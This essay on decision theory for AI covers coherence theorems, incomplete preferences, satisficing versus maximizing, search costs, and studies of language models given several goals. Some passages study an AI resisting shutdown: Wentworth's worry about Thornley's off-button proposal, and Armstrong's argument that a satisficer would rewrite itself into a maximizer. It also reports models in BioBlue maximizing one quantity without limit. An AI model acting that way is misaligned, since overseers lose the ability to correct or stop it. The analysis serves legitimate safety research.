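Some writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern them, but it assumes complete preferences.

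John Wentworth and David Lorell reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Not Subagents* (2023), arguing that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must be maximizing utility. Thornley objected that they had considered only one rule for an agent with gaps, which is to refuse any swap that lowers one of its utility functions. This rule blocks the pump above but fails when the offers come in the other order. An agent that starts with A would refuse C, so it would never be offered A+.

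Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a rule that handles both cases. The agent compares whole plans and rules out any that it ranks below another available plan. If it later has several acceptable plans to choose from, it also avoids any that were worse than another of them at an earlier stage. The table shows where an agent might end up.

| Rule | Starts with A+, offered C and then A | Starts with A, offered C and then A+ |
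|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse any swap that isn't for something worse | A+, C or A | A, C or A+ |
| Refuse any swap that lowers someone's utility | A+ | A |
| Petersen's rule | A+ or C | C or A+ |

Only Petersen's rule excludes A in both columns. Petersen proves that an agent that follows the rule and has stable preferences over plans never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. The agent can still regret its choice if it is wrong about which offers are coming, but so can an agent with a complete ranking.

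Wentworth replied in the comments that the gaps then make no difference to what the agent does, because it picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. This worried him because Petersen was defending a proposal by Thornley for an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. The proposal requires the AI to have no preference between outcomes in which someone presses its off button and outcomes in which nobody does. If the AI begins by choosing a plan in which nobody presses the button, it might try to stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen agreed that his rule isn't enough to prevent this without the other parts of Thornley's proposal.

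Petersen denied, however, that a complete ranking would predict the agent's choices. Suppose the agent may choose either A+ or C when A is also available. A complete ranking could allow this if A+ and C tied. But then C+, which is (1, 9.1), would have to beat A+, and the agent would have to choose C+ when offered A+, C and C+, whereas it might still choose A+.

Wentworth is right about any single series of choices, since we can always find a complete ranking that fits it afterwards. As with the employer who interviews in alphabetical order, that ranking need not be the agent's own objective. The gaps in the agent's preferences show up when we repeat the choice or change the options. They also show up when its choices depend on options it gave up earlier, which it needs to keep a record of. For example, two agents may have the same preferences and both hold C, yet only one of them accepts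 A, because the other once gave up A+.

So the money pump doesn't force a capable agent to complete its ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Thornley and Petersen to argue that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. A designer could still prefer a complete ranking because it is simpler, but it requires weights that the stakeholders may not accept.

### Hard choices and AI

Real AI systems may have no gaps in their preferences to preserve. Wang argues that current AI agents can't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones, because their designers build them as optimizers. This applies to both usual ways of pursuing several objectives at once.

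One of these is the weighted sum. A self-driving car may combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one cost and follow the trajectory with the lowest cost. Engineers choose the weights by testing how well the car drives, and Wang notes that nobody claims the weights express a defensible view about how to distribute risk. Any two trajectories have either different costs or the same cost, so a gap in the ranking can't arise.

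The other is Pareto optimization, which removes dominated options and returns the rest. Suppose a shopper chooses between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, so the algorithm returns both, whether the shopper is exactly indifferent or can't compare them. It also doesn't distinguish hard choices from obvious ones. If someone had to choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, it would return both options, because each offers something the other lacks.

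Data about people's choices doesn't contain the missing information either. If someone goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, they may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over. A system trained on the choice alone can't distinguish these cases. We also can't detect a hard choice from a system's uncertainty about what to do, since an even split between two actions could also mean that they are equally good or that the system lacks information. A language model can write that a choice is hard, but Wang thinks it is then predicting what people would write rather than weighing the options itself.

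As a remedy, Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and having it form a preference only when they all agree, but does not test this. It is a practical version of the set of utility functions. With one model weighted 5:4 and another 4:5, the agent would be unable to rank A against C, even after a small improvement turned A into A+.

The remedy requires someone to decide how far apart the weights may be, and that determines which choices count as hard. With these two models, (11, 1) is incomparable with C but (11.1, 1) is better, although it is hard to believe that a person's uncertainty would end so abruptly. The agent would also mistake many ties for incomparability. Even if equal weights were right, so that A and C tied, the models would rank them differently. Still, the remedy uses ordinary weighted sums, which suggests that the limitation comes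 from giving an agent only one weighted sum and could be fixed without abandoning optimization altogether.

On Wang's account, a person resolves a hard choice by forming a preference through deliberation. Sartre's student would do this if he rethought what mattered to him and became someone who preferred to fight. Tossing a coin or imposing a set of weights produces a decision but leaves the choice unresolved. No current AI system can revise its own objectives as freely as people can, so an agent that recognized a hard choice still couldn't resolve it, and could only pick arbitrarily or ask a person. Asking is often impractical. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver, for example, would be useless and dangerous.

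Wang doesn't conclude that we should build AI systems that can resolve hard choices, because a system that can change its own objectives might change them in ways that harm people. For an agent that serves the public, picking arbitrarily also has an advantage. If A+ and C are both maximal, a lottery gives both people a chance, whereas an agent that changed its objectives to prefer A+ would side with one of them.

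### Are hard choices only a matter of ignorance?

A minority of philosophers think incomparability doesn't exist. They hold that for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal, and that a choice is hard only because we don't know which of these is true. Wang calls this view epistemicism and cites Paul Forrester's *Epistemicism and Commensurability* (2022).

Epistemicists can explain the small-improvement test without assuming any gaps in the ranking. If you lift two closed suitcases and can't tell which is heavier, adding a sock to one won't help you decide, but their weights are still comparable. Similarly, the student's hesitation might show only that he doesn't know how much his mother's happiness matters compared with the fight against the Nazis.

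Wang replies that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. This shows that the difficulty isn't ignorance of the consequences. But an epistemicist can say that the student still wouldn't know how much each consequence matters, which he couldn't learn from any forecast. Wang rejects epistemicism, as most philosophers in the field do, but doesn't try to refute it.

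The disagreement affects what an agent should do with a range of weights. If all the weights from 4:5 to 5:4 are permissible and none is correct, A+ and C are incomparable and the agent may choose either. If one weighting is correct but unknown, the agent can average over the possibilities. For example, if it thinks 5:4 and 4:5 are equally likely to be right, A and C each have an expected score of 45 and A+ has 45.45. The agent should then choose A+ because of the small improvement that made no difference before.

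Averaging the scores would restore Hagen's maximizer, since it gives the agent a complete ranking. But the agent needs a probability for each weighting and a common scale for the scores, and people may disagree about both. If epistemicism is false, averaging also creates a ranking where there was none, and as a result the first person gets 9.1 instead of 1.

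## Choosing by many separate measures

Being unable to rank two options gives an agent no reason to take a third that is worse than both, so SteveG needs more than incomparability to show that an agent must satisfice. SteveG also argues that a mind with many measures can only do well enough on each. Thresholds are useful when there are many measures, because comparing options by dominance then rules out very few of them. But an agent can use thresholds without ever accepting less than it could have had.

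### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

SteveG's word "orthogonal" could mean that two measures *differ in kind*, with no agreed rate of exchange between them (the sense used so far). It could also mean that they are *uncorrelated*, so an option's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. Or it could mean that they *conflict*, so the available options that score higher on one score lower on the other.

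Suppose a worker has four job offers, one for each combination of high or low salary and warm or cold climate. Salary and climate differ in kind, and they are uncorrelated across the four jobs. Yet for a worker who likes money and sunshine, the well-paid job in the warm place is clearly the best. If the employer withdraws that offer, the worker has to choose between the well-paid cold job and the badly paid warm one, and neither is better without a rate of exchange between salary and climate.

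Two sisters dividing £100 are in the opposite position, because their shares are the same kind of thing but giving one sister more always leaves less for the other. An agent that counts every pound equally, whoever gets it, ranks all the divisions as tied rather than incomparable.

A best option is missing only if the measures both differ in kind and rank the leading options differently. A lack of correlation alone doesn't rule out a best option, although it affects how often the measures conflict.

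Conflict also depends on which options exist. *Shared value economics* (Salas-Molina, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Bistaffa, 2020) discusses a company licensed to run shared self-driving cars. Each extra pound of revenue costs the riders a pound. But riders gain at the same price if the company matches them better or shortens their wait. In one illustration, when the riders' benefit is halfway up its range, the improvement raises the company's revenue from 50% to 87.5% of its own range. A new option can ease a conflict that no choice of weights could remove.

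### Risk and return

SteveG's example was an investment portfolio. A common way to combine its two measures is to score each portfolio by μ − (λ/2)σ², where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (roughly how far returns typically are from the average), and λ measures the investor's aversion to risk.

Suppose an investor divides her savings between a safe account that pays 2% a year and a share fund with an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 20%. If she puts a fraction x into the fund, the score is 0.02 + 0.05x − (λ/2) × 0.04x². This is highest when x = 1.25/λ, so she needs only λ to find her best portfolio.

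To estimate λ, an adviser could ask the investor how much of her savings she would give up to avoid a coin toss that raises or lowers them by 20%. The toss has an average of zero and a variance of 0.04, so its score is −0.02λ. If she would pay 4%, λ is 2 and she should put 62.5% of her money into the fund, while if she would pay 10%, λ is 5 and she should put in 25%.

Few people know whether they would pay 4% or 10%. In *Superintelligence 12*, SteveG remarks that when someone tries to work out a decision-maker's risk aversion, the decision-maker often "just rebels". In this example, underestimating λ does more harm than overestimating it. If λ is really 5, putting 62.5% into the fund scores about 1.2%, which is worse than leaving everything in the account, while the best portfolio scores 2.6%. If λ is really 2, putting only 25% into the fund scores 3.0% instead of 3.6%.

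This shows only that λ is hard to measure. The investor may still have a best portfolio. But if she has no exact λ and finds every value from 2 to 5 equally acceptable, any share from 25% to 62.5% is maximal. She can still rule out putting 80% into the fund without using an exact rate of exchange or a threshold, because 62.5% scores higher for every λ in her range.

SteveG added that investors screen out the duds first instead of studying every security in full. That saves work, but it can go wrong if they judge each security separately. Suppose one share has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, while another has 5% and 25%. The second looks like a dud because it offers less return for more risk. But if the two prices always move in exactly opposite directions, a portfolio with five-ninths in the first and four-ninths in the second returns about 5.6% with no risk. Investors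 should therefore check for dominance among whole portfolios rather than individual securities.

### How quickly dominance stops helping

With two measures, removing dominated options can shrink a long list to a handful. The effect fades quickly as the number of measures grows. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options whose scores on each measure are random and independent of their scores on the others.

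| Number of measures | Average number of undominated options |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

Jon Bentley and colleagues gave a way to calculate these averages in *On the Average Number of Maxima in a Set of Vectors and Applications* (1978). Write A(n, d) for the average number of undominated options among n options with d measures. With one measure only the top scorer survives, so A(n, 1) = 1. For more measures,

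A(n, d) = A(1, d − 1)/1 + A(2, d − 1)/2 + … + A(n, d − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking the options from best to worst on the first measure. Only options ranked higher can dominate the one in place i, and they must also beat it on every other measure. So the option in place i is undominated exactly when it is undominated among the top i options on the other d − 1 measures. On average, A(i, d − 1) of those i options are undominated on those measures, and each is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance is A(i, d − 1)/i. Adding these chances for all the places gives the formula. With three options and two measures, the average number of undominated options is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.8.

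The number of surviving options grows rapidly because one random option beats another on all ten measures only once in 1,024 comparisons. Correlation between the measures greatly changes how many survive. If all ten ranked the options in the same order, only one option would survive, whereas two measures with opposite rankings would leave all 1,000. People agree about a lot, since hardly anyone wants contaminated water or collapsing bridges, so an agent serving the public could discard many bad plans. But it should expect that almost any switch between the remaining plans would harm somebody.

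These figures show how little guidance is left once an agent refuses to merge its measures. SteveG could cite them as evidence that an agent with many measures can't optimize, but an agent can use a weighted sum to find a top option as easily with ten measures as with two. The 765 surviving options are also all maximal, so an agent that picks one of them at random still isn't a satisficer.

### A threshold for each measure

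Thresholds can narrow the list where dominance fails to. If an option must reach the 20th percentile on all ten measures, it passes with probability 0.8¹⁰, so about 107 of the 1,000 options pass on average. If it must reach the median on all ten, about one passes on average, and there is a 38% chance that none does.

This use of thresholds goes back to Simon's 1955 paper, in which an option can have several payoffs that the agent can't add together, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. When a group decides, the payoffs might be those of its different members, which is close to the case SteveG and Hagen were discussing. An option is satisfactory if every payoff reaches its own threshold.

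If two people each have a threshold of 5, option B (6, 6) passes while A (9, 1) and C (1, 9) fail. The agent doesn't need to know how much one person's gain is worth compared with the other's. But the choice of thresholds still affects whom the result favors. If the first person's threshold rose to 7 and the second person's dropped to 1, only A would pass. People would therefore argue over thresholds instead of weights, which may be easier to settle because people can say what they need more readily than what a unit of their utility is worth.

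Goal programming turns this idea into a calculation. In the version that Salas-Molina and colleagues link to Simon, person j has utility uⱼ, a target bⱼ and a weight wⱼ that represents bargaining power. Utility is uⱼ = bⱼ + δⱼ⁺ − δⱼ⁻, where δⱼ⁺ is the amount above the target and δⱼ⁻ is the amount below it. The analyst minimizes the sum of wⱼ(δⱼ⁺ + δⱼ⁻)/bⱼ.

Taken literally, the formula penalizes options for exceeding their targets as well as for falling short. With targets of 5 and equal weights, (5, 5) has a penalty of 0 and (8, 8) has a penalty of 0.6, so the worse option wins. B (6, 6) ties with D (4, 4), at 0.2 each. Such a penalty makes sense for a dose of medicine, where too much is as bad as too little, but not for people's utilities. If the analyst counts only shortfalls, B beats D, but (5, 5) and (8, 8) tie because both reach their targets.

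Goal programming is a form of optimization. It divides each person's shortfall by their target and multiplies the result by a weight, which sets how much one person's shortfall counts relative to another's. An agent that uses goal programming therefore has a combined objective, which depends partly on the targets.

Salas-Molina and colleagues contrast it with compromise programming, which has no targets and looks for the option closest to an ideal point where everyone gets their maximum. "Closest" can mean having the smallest total shortfall or the smallest maximum shortfall, and there are other measures between these two. Suppose the options are A (9, 1), C (1, 9) and the weak compromise D (4, 4), so the ideal point is (9, 9). The total shortfall is 8 for A and C and 10 for D, so the first measure favours A or C. The largest single shortfall is 8 for A and C but only 5 for D, so the second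 measure favours D, which no weighted sum could favour.

Aspiration adaptation theory, which the economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten began to develop in 1962, does not combine an agent's goals into one objective. The agent has a separate aspiration level for each goal and changes these levels one step at a time. If it can meet all its current levels, it raises the level of the most urgent goal that it can still raise. If it can't, it lowers the level of the goal on which it is most willing to accept less.

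Suppose the only options are B, which gives (6, 6), and E, which gives (9, 4), and both people's aspiration levels start at 4. If the first person's goal is more urgent, the agent raises that level to 9, which only E can meet. It then can't raise the second person's level, so it takes E. If the second person's goal is more urgent, the agent raises that level to 6, then raises the first person's to 6 as well, and takes B. The order of urgency therefore determines the choice, as weights otherwise would.

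An agent that follows these steps to the end never ranks options by a single number, so it fits SteveG's description of a mind that keeps its measures separate. But it stops only when it can't raise any threshold by another step, so no available option can then be a full step better on one measure and as good on all the others. Although the agent works by adjusting thresholds, it therefore ends with an option that is maximal to within one step.

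### Accepting (5, 5) when (8, 8) is available

Fixed thresholds can produce a much worse result. If both thresholds are 5, an agent may accept (5, 5) even though it knows that (8, 8) is available. Each person then gets 3 units less than they could have. The choice can't be justified by calling the options incomparable, because (8, 8) dominates (5, 5).

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in ethics. Consequentialists judge actions by how good their outcomes are. Maximizing consequentialists require the best outcome, however much the person acting must sacrifice, while satisficing consequentialists require only an outcome that is good enough. Philip Pettit examined a rule that Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, describes as roughly choosing the first option above a threshold.

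In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions of the view and argues that they all permit people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose the outcome will be (8, 8) if the agent does nothing. A rule that permits any outcome in which both numbers are at least 5 also permits the agent to intervene and bring about (5, 5) instead. Slater writes in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that philosophers have widely rejected the theory for more than twenty years because of permissions like this.

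A defender could deny that a better option always gives an agent a stronger reason to choose it. *We Are Optimizers* considers the argument that if an option's price makes it attractive, an agent has even more reason to choose an otherwise identical option with a 20% better price. It also notes the reply that this argument treats a better price as a better reason, and so assumes that satisficing is irrational. That reply may have some force when an agent chooses only for itself. It is hard to accept when the agent acts for two people who would both be better off with (8, 8), because their preferences give the agent a stronger reason to choose that option, whether or not the agent notices it.

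Tenenbaum argues that a permission to take anything good enough is either implausible or consistent with maximizing. A general permission would let someone offered $150,000 and $160,000 for the same house take the lower offer when all else is equal, which they shouldn't do. A permission limited to special circumstances is easier to defend. For example, a seller may accept $150,000 if holding out for more would mean months of worry. But a maximizer can justify the same choice, because the seller wants peace of mind as well as money. The seller satisfices on price while maximizing over all their preferences together.

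Tenenbaum also finds gaps in a preference ordering to be an excuse compatible with maximizing. Using many separate measures creates such gaps, so the excuse applies to the choice between A and C, but not to the choice between (5, 5) and (8, 8).

Tenenbaum's own defence of satisficing doesn't rely on human limitations. Most ends are vague and take many separate actions to achieve. For example, Mary wants to run a marathon, and any of a range of dates would do. Tenenbaum argues that a rational agent can't maximize with ends like these, and so has to follow a rule of satisficing. A ministry that wants decent schools and a reliable health service is in a similar position, since neither goal has an exact point at which it is achieved. Tenenbaum may well be right about what it takes to pursue a vague goal, but vagueness doesn't give the ministry a reason to choose a plan that serves the schools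 and the hospitals worse than another plan would.

Chappell (2017) repairs satisficing consequentialism by using thresholds to set limits within which the agent maximizes. As Slater describes it, the limit is on how much willpower a situation can demand, and people must do at least as much good as they could with that much effort. Slater isn't persuaded. A willpower limit may not apply to an AI that serves the public, but the AI can use the same structure with a minimum for each person as the limit.

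Maximizing within the limits requires some objective. A weaker repair, which requires none, is to accept an option only if it meets every threshold and no available option dominates it. The agent then rejects (5, 5) in favour of (8, 8). If the options were (9, 6) and (6, 9) instead, both would pass and the agent could take either. Any option that dominates one meeting every threshold also meets every threshold, so if some option in a finite list meets the thresholds, at least one will satisfy both conditions.

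With this repair, the agent is no longer a satisficer in the relevant sense, because it never accepts an option when it ranks an available one higher. Richardson's *Satisficing* (2009) makes a distinction that closely fits SteveG's argument, between the correct but "relatively banal" insight that we can't optimize when trading off incommensurable values and a specific strategy of deliberately not optimizing. Separate measures can support the banal insight, but they don't justify a strategy that passes over (8, 8).

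### Merging two thresholds with a minimum

A commenter under *Satisficers want to become maximisers* objected that Armstrong's argument fails for an agent that wants enough of several things, because maximizing one could ruin another. Armstrong thought such an agent was no different from one with a single threshold. He replied that if the agent requires E(U₁) > N₁ and E(U₂) > N₂, we can define U₃ as the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ and require E(U₃) > 0.

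The two requirements agree when outcomes are certain, since the smaller margin is positive exactly when both are, but they can differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss leads to margins of (+2, −1) or (−1, +2). Each person's average margin is +0.5, so the option meets both original thresholds. But the smaller margin is −1 either way, so E(U₃) = −1 and the option fails.

The mistake can only make the test stricter. Any option that passes Armstrong's test also passes both original ones, because the smaller margin never exceeds either person's margin, so its average can't exceed either person's average. His test depends on how the worse-off person fares in each outcome, while the separate thresholds depend on how each person fares on average. Someone who cares about the final result may prefer the stricter test. But it would reject a fair coin toss for a kidney if each patient's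 threshold is 0.4, even though the toss gives both an expected utility of 0.5.

Averaging the smaller margin also makes the result depend on the units used for each person's utility. Suppose the margins are (+3, +3) if a coin lands heads and (+1, −2) if it lands tails. The smaller margins are 3 and −2, so their average is 0.5 and the option passes. If we measure the second person's utility in units one-tenth the size, the margins become (+3, +30) and (+1, −20). The average of the smaller margins is now −8.5 and the option fails, though nobody's situation has changed. The option passes the two original thresholds on either scale, because applying them doesn't require comparing one person's units with another's, as taking the minimum does.

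We can express the original requirement exactly by taking the averages first and then the minimum, so that the smaller of E(U₁) − N₁ and E(U₂) − N₂ must be positive. The same change of order distinguishes min(E[clips], 9) from E[min(clips, 9)]. This minimum isn't the expected value of any utility function, but an agent can still maximize it. Armstrong's broader point therefore still holds, because if some option meets both thresholds, a machine that maximized the smaller average margin would meet them too, and an agent that could build such a machine might do so.

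The commenter also thought that a longer list of goals would protect the goals left off it, because any forgotten goal would be more likely to be connected with something on the list. People care about hundreds or thousands of things, so an agent that looked after a large share of them might find it hard to fail completely on the rest. Armstrong answered only that combining the goals was sensible but that satisficing the combination was not. The commenter's argument depends on correlation. Clean air may be safe if public health is on the list. But if a forgotten goal is uncorrelated with everything listed, we can't infer anything about it from the listed thresholds being met, and if it competes with the listed goals for the same resources, adding more goals makes the outcome for it worse.

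### People, firms and language models

People do satisfice, as SteveG said, but they also do it when choosing by a single measure. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin asked people to choose from lists of money prizes. Each amount was written as a string of additions and subtractions, so it took some effort to work out. The researchers recorded each person's provisional choices over time as well as the final one. Most participants went through the options one by one and stopped at the first prize above some level, and that level varied with the type of problem.

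The participants had nothing to trade off, since more money was always better. The work of examining the list stopped them from finding the best prize. The experiment therefore supports Simon's picture of human choice, but not the idea that separate measures cause satisficing. It doesn't show whether the same limits apply to a much more capable machine.

Firms come closer to SteveG's case because they have to answer to customers, employees, suppliers and investors at once. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Michael Jensen (2001) argued that nobody can maximize in more than one dimension unless the dimensions rise and fall together. A manager told to increase profits, market share and everything else has no principled way to choose between them. He thought stakeholder theory, which tells managers to consider everyone affected by the firm, fails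 for this reason and also makes managers unaccountable, because they can defend almost any decision as good for somebody.

Jensen proposed a single objective, the long-run value of the firm. A manager should spend an extra dollar on employees or customers if it adds at least a dollar to that value. This gives the firm a rate of exchange, but it counts people's interests only as far as they affect the firm's value, which is hardly what SteveG or Hagen had in mind for an AI serving humanity. Jensen's complaint about accountability is stronger, and it applies to an agent facing 765 undominated options. If the agent may choose any of them, the people it serves have little basis for objecting to its choice.

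*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tests thresholds more directly with SITAlign, a method that steers a language model while it writes. The designer picks a primary goal, such as helpfulness, and sets a threshold for each of the others, such as harmlessness. Before adding each token (a word or part of one), the method takes ten candidates, estimates how the finished answer would score on every goal, and favours the candidates that do well on the primary goal while keeping the others above their thresholds.

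The case for a threshold came from a small experiment. The researchers generated 20 answers to each test question and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or more to be harmless, so the researchers concluded there was little need to push the score higher. When they tried different thresholds, the gain in harmlessness levelled off at the stricter ones, while helpfulness fell.

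They then compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the two goals. GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers were at least as good as a baseline model's. SITAlign did 22.3% better on helpfulness while meeting its threshold for harmlessness, but the weighted sum did better on harmlessness. This mixed result doesn't establish that thresholds work better than weights, and a weighted sum with more weight on helpfulness might have come closer to SITAlign's result.

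The method isn't satisficing in SteveG's sense either, because it maximizes one goal within limits, as Chappell recommends. It multiplies each secondary goal by a weight and adds everything up. The weight is zero when the goal's threshold is easy to meet and rises when it is hard to meet. The designer chooses the thresholds, and the algorithm works out matching weights separately at each step. The thresholds apply to averages, so a risky continuation can pass if there is enough chance of a very safe one, much as the expectation satisficer accepts a long shot.

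SteveG's claim that a mind with many goals naturally settles for enough of each implies that models given several bounded goals should do so too. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested this in *BioBlue* (2025), using long series of simple decisions. In some of the tasks, a model had to keep two quantities near their targets, as an animal does with food and water. The models often managed well at first, then began increasing one quantity without limit and neglecting the other, even though a satisficer could have met both goals at every step.

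## Search costs and what greater capability changes

People often satisfice largely because comparing options takes them time and effort. A machine that compares options a million times faster may have less reason to, although SteveG wrote in *Superintelligence 12*, "People satisfice, and so would an intelligent machine." SteveG had anticipated this objection in an earlier comment, which cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the point that optimizing takes explosively more computing time as a machine builds more knowledge about the world into its decisions.

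### A maximizer that counts the cost of search

TRIZ-Ingenieur's worry about a maximizer that never stops simulating is justified if the machine treats computing as free. But people want electricity for other things, so an objective that combines their preferences already includes the cost of electricity. A machine that runs up a huge bill for a tiny improvement therefore scores worse on that objective than one that stops.

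Suppose an agent sees offers one at a time. Each is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1, and each costs c to see. If the best offer so far is worth r, the next one beats it with probability 1 − r, and by (1 − r)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from one more look is therefore (1 − r)²/2. The agent should keep looking while this exceeds c, so it accepts any offer above r = 1 − √(2c), where the expected gain equals c. Planning several looks ahead doesn't change the rule, because the gain from another look only shrinks as the best offer improves.

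| Cost per offer | Accepts any offer above | Offers seen, on average | Total search cost, on average | Value of accepted offer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

When the cost of each look falls by a factor of 400, the agent looks at twenty times as many offers, and its total search cost falls to a twentieth. Its threshold rises towards 1 without reaching it. An agent that accepted only an offer of exactly 1 would search forever, as TRIZ-Ingenieur feared. Its costs would grow without limit, so it would be very poor at maximizing value after costs.

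An agent with a fixed threshold of 0.5 gains much less from lower search costs than one that calculates its threshold. On average, it sees two offers and accepts one worth 0.75. When each offer costs 0.02, it ends up with 0.71 after costs, and the other agent gets 0.8. When each offer costs 0.00005, it gets 0.75 and the other gets 0.99. A more capable machine, which can search at lower cost, therefore loses more by using a fixed threshold.

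Serving more people can also make a longer search worthwhile. If one plan affects everybody, an improvement is worth a hundred times as much in total when there are a hundred times as many people. If examining a plan costs the same as before, this is equivalent to dividing c by 100, and the gap between the threshold and 1 shrinks to a tenth of its size. SteveG expected the opposite, that serving billions of people would push a machine towards accepting a plan that is good enough. He could reply that examining a plan for billions of people costs more than examining one for a village. If the cost rises in proportion to the population, the two effects cancel out.

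The climb towards a maximum also depends on offers having one. Suppose offers have no upper limit and the chance that an offer exceeds x is e⁻ˣ. The expected gain from another look is then e⁻ʳ, where r is the threshold. Setting this equal to the cost c of a look gives a threshold of ln(1/c), which is 3.9 when offers cost 0.02 and 9.9 when they cost 0.00005. The agent sees 1/c offers on average, so cheaper computing gets it better offers while its average total cost stays at 1.

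None of this helps with the ten-paperclip agent, which really does lose nothing by checking. Its objective is at fault because it leaves out what everyone else loses when the agent checks.

### Deliberating about deliberation

The formula for r assumes that the agent knows what offers to expect and what each one costs, but a real agent has to find this out. The economist John Conlisk stressed that deciding how long to deliberate itself takes deliberation. The agent could study how best to estimate the range of offers, then how long that study should last, and so on, so it would never act if it had to optimize at every level first.

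The stakes may shrink from one level to the next, though. Suppose each offer costs 0.005, which makes the best threshold 0.9. If the agent guesses 0.8 or 0.95 instead, it ends up with 0.875 after costs rather than 0.9. Further thought about the threshold is then worth at most 0.025, so the agent should go with its guess if thinking would cost more than that. But if it guesses 0.99, it will look at 100 offers on average, spend 0.5 on them and end up with 0.495. So an agent that is unsure of the right threshold should probably guess low.

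Conlisk's regress does mean Hagen has to concede that every agent, however capable, eventually acts on some rule it hasn't compared with all the alternatives. But that rule could be to search for an hour and take the best option found, which isn't a satisficer's rule.

### Problems that stay hard

Under some methods of combining preferences, a best option exists but no known procedure can reliably find it in a reasonable time. One such method is the mathematician John Kemeny's rule, which picks the group ranking with the fewest disagreements. A disagreement is counted each time a person ranks a pair of options in the opposite order from the group ranking. In the cycle over the park, the library and the pool, the rankings "park, library, pool", "library, pool, park" and "pool, park, library" each have four disagreements, and the other three rankings have five. Kemeny's rule therefore gives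 three tied winners, whereas majority voting gave none.

With three options there are only six rankings to check. With twenty there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take 77 years at a billion a second. A faster method finds the best ranking of each small group of options and uses those results to rank larger groups. Twenty options form only about a million groups, but each added option doubles the number, so a hundred options form about 10³⁰. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more options in the same time. The problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists doubt that any method avoids this kind of growth in every case.

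Allocating indivisible items is similar when the value of one item depends on having another, as with a left and a right shoe. There are about 3.5 billion ways to divide twenty items among three people and about 10¹⁹ ways to divide forty. The agent also has to learn what people want. Twenty items form about a million possible bundles, and a faster computer doesn't help anyone state a value for each.

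But having more people doesn't by itself make these problems hard. If an agent is allocating one divisible resource and everyone's utility is logarithmic, each person's share is proportional to their weight, so computing the shares for a billion people takes little more than a billion divisions. The hardness results also concern worst cases. When one option beats every other by a majority, Kemeny's rule always puts it first, so an agent that needs only a winner from a hundred options can find it by counting the votes for each of the 4,950 pairs.

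A more capable agent can also think of more plans, which makes its search harder. A plan made up of twenty yes-or-no decisions has about a million versions, and one with forty has about a trillion. A machine that became a million times faster could check every version of a plan with twenty more decisions, but if it also learned to make plans with thirty more decisions, it would check a smaller share of the versions than before.

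Searching a small share of the possible plans may still be enough. The best of 1,000 plans drawn at random from a trillion is, on average, in the top 0.1%. If the plans' values are spread evenly, that plan is nearly as good as the best one. But if nearly all the benefit comes from a few hundred exceptional plans, the sample will almost certainly miss them.

### Approximate optimization is different from satisficing

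Limits on computing explain why an agent might miss the best option, but not why it would turn down a better one it had found. Suppose two agents each hold a plan worth 0.93. The first stopped searching because it ran out of computing time, and the second because the plan passed its threshold of 0.9. Someone then gives both agents a finished plan worth 0.97 that takes no effort to check or adopt. The first agent adopts the new plan, but the second has no reason to, because its current plan already passes its threshold.

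The agent that ran out of budget is an approximate optimizer, meaning that it takes the best option it has found. It may not strictly be a maximizer, because a plan it never examined could be better. But it still seeks the best option, and its results will improve as computing gets cheaper. SteveG's appeal to limited computing supports a prediction that machines will be like this agent, but not that they will be like the other.

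People often use "satisficer" for both. In the comments on Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer*, one reader lists several ways to model a satisficer:

- stop on reaching 90% of the maximum;
- stop after a fixed number of steps and take the best option found;
- stop when improvements become too slow;
- accept the first option that meets the constraints.

As search methods, all of these rules can fairly be described as optimization procedures with different stopping conditions. But an agent using the second rule would accept an improvement that took no effort to get, while one using the last would ignore it.

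### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

A sufficiently capable machine might rewrite itself as well as search faster. Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an expectation satisficer that could rewrite itself to be a maximiser probably would.

1. A maximizer and a satisficer with the same utility function differ only when the satisficer picks something with a lower expected utility.
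2. So the expected utility is at least as high with a maximizer at work as with a satisficer, unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.
3. If the satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it would therefore also meet the threshold by becoming a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self.
4. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to succeed.

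Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are about as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless someone programs them extremely well not to use this trick.

The first three steps show only that the agent *may* rewrite itself. Step 4 adds that rewriting is easier, but a threshold on expected utility gives the agent no preference for easy options. A commenter asked why a satisficer that was already doing well enough wouldn't stay as it was. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the requirement by itself, while staying a satisficer might not.

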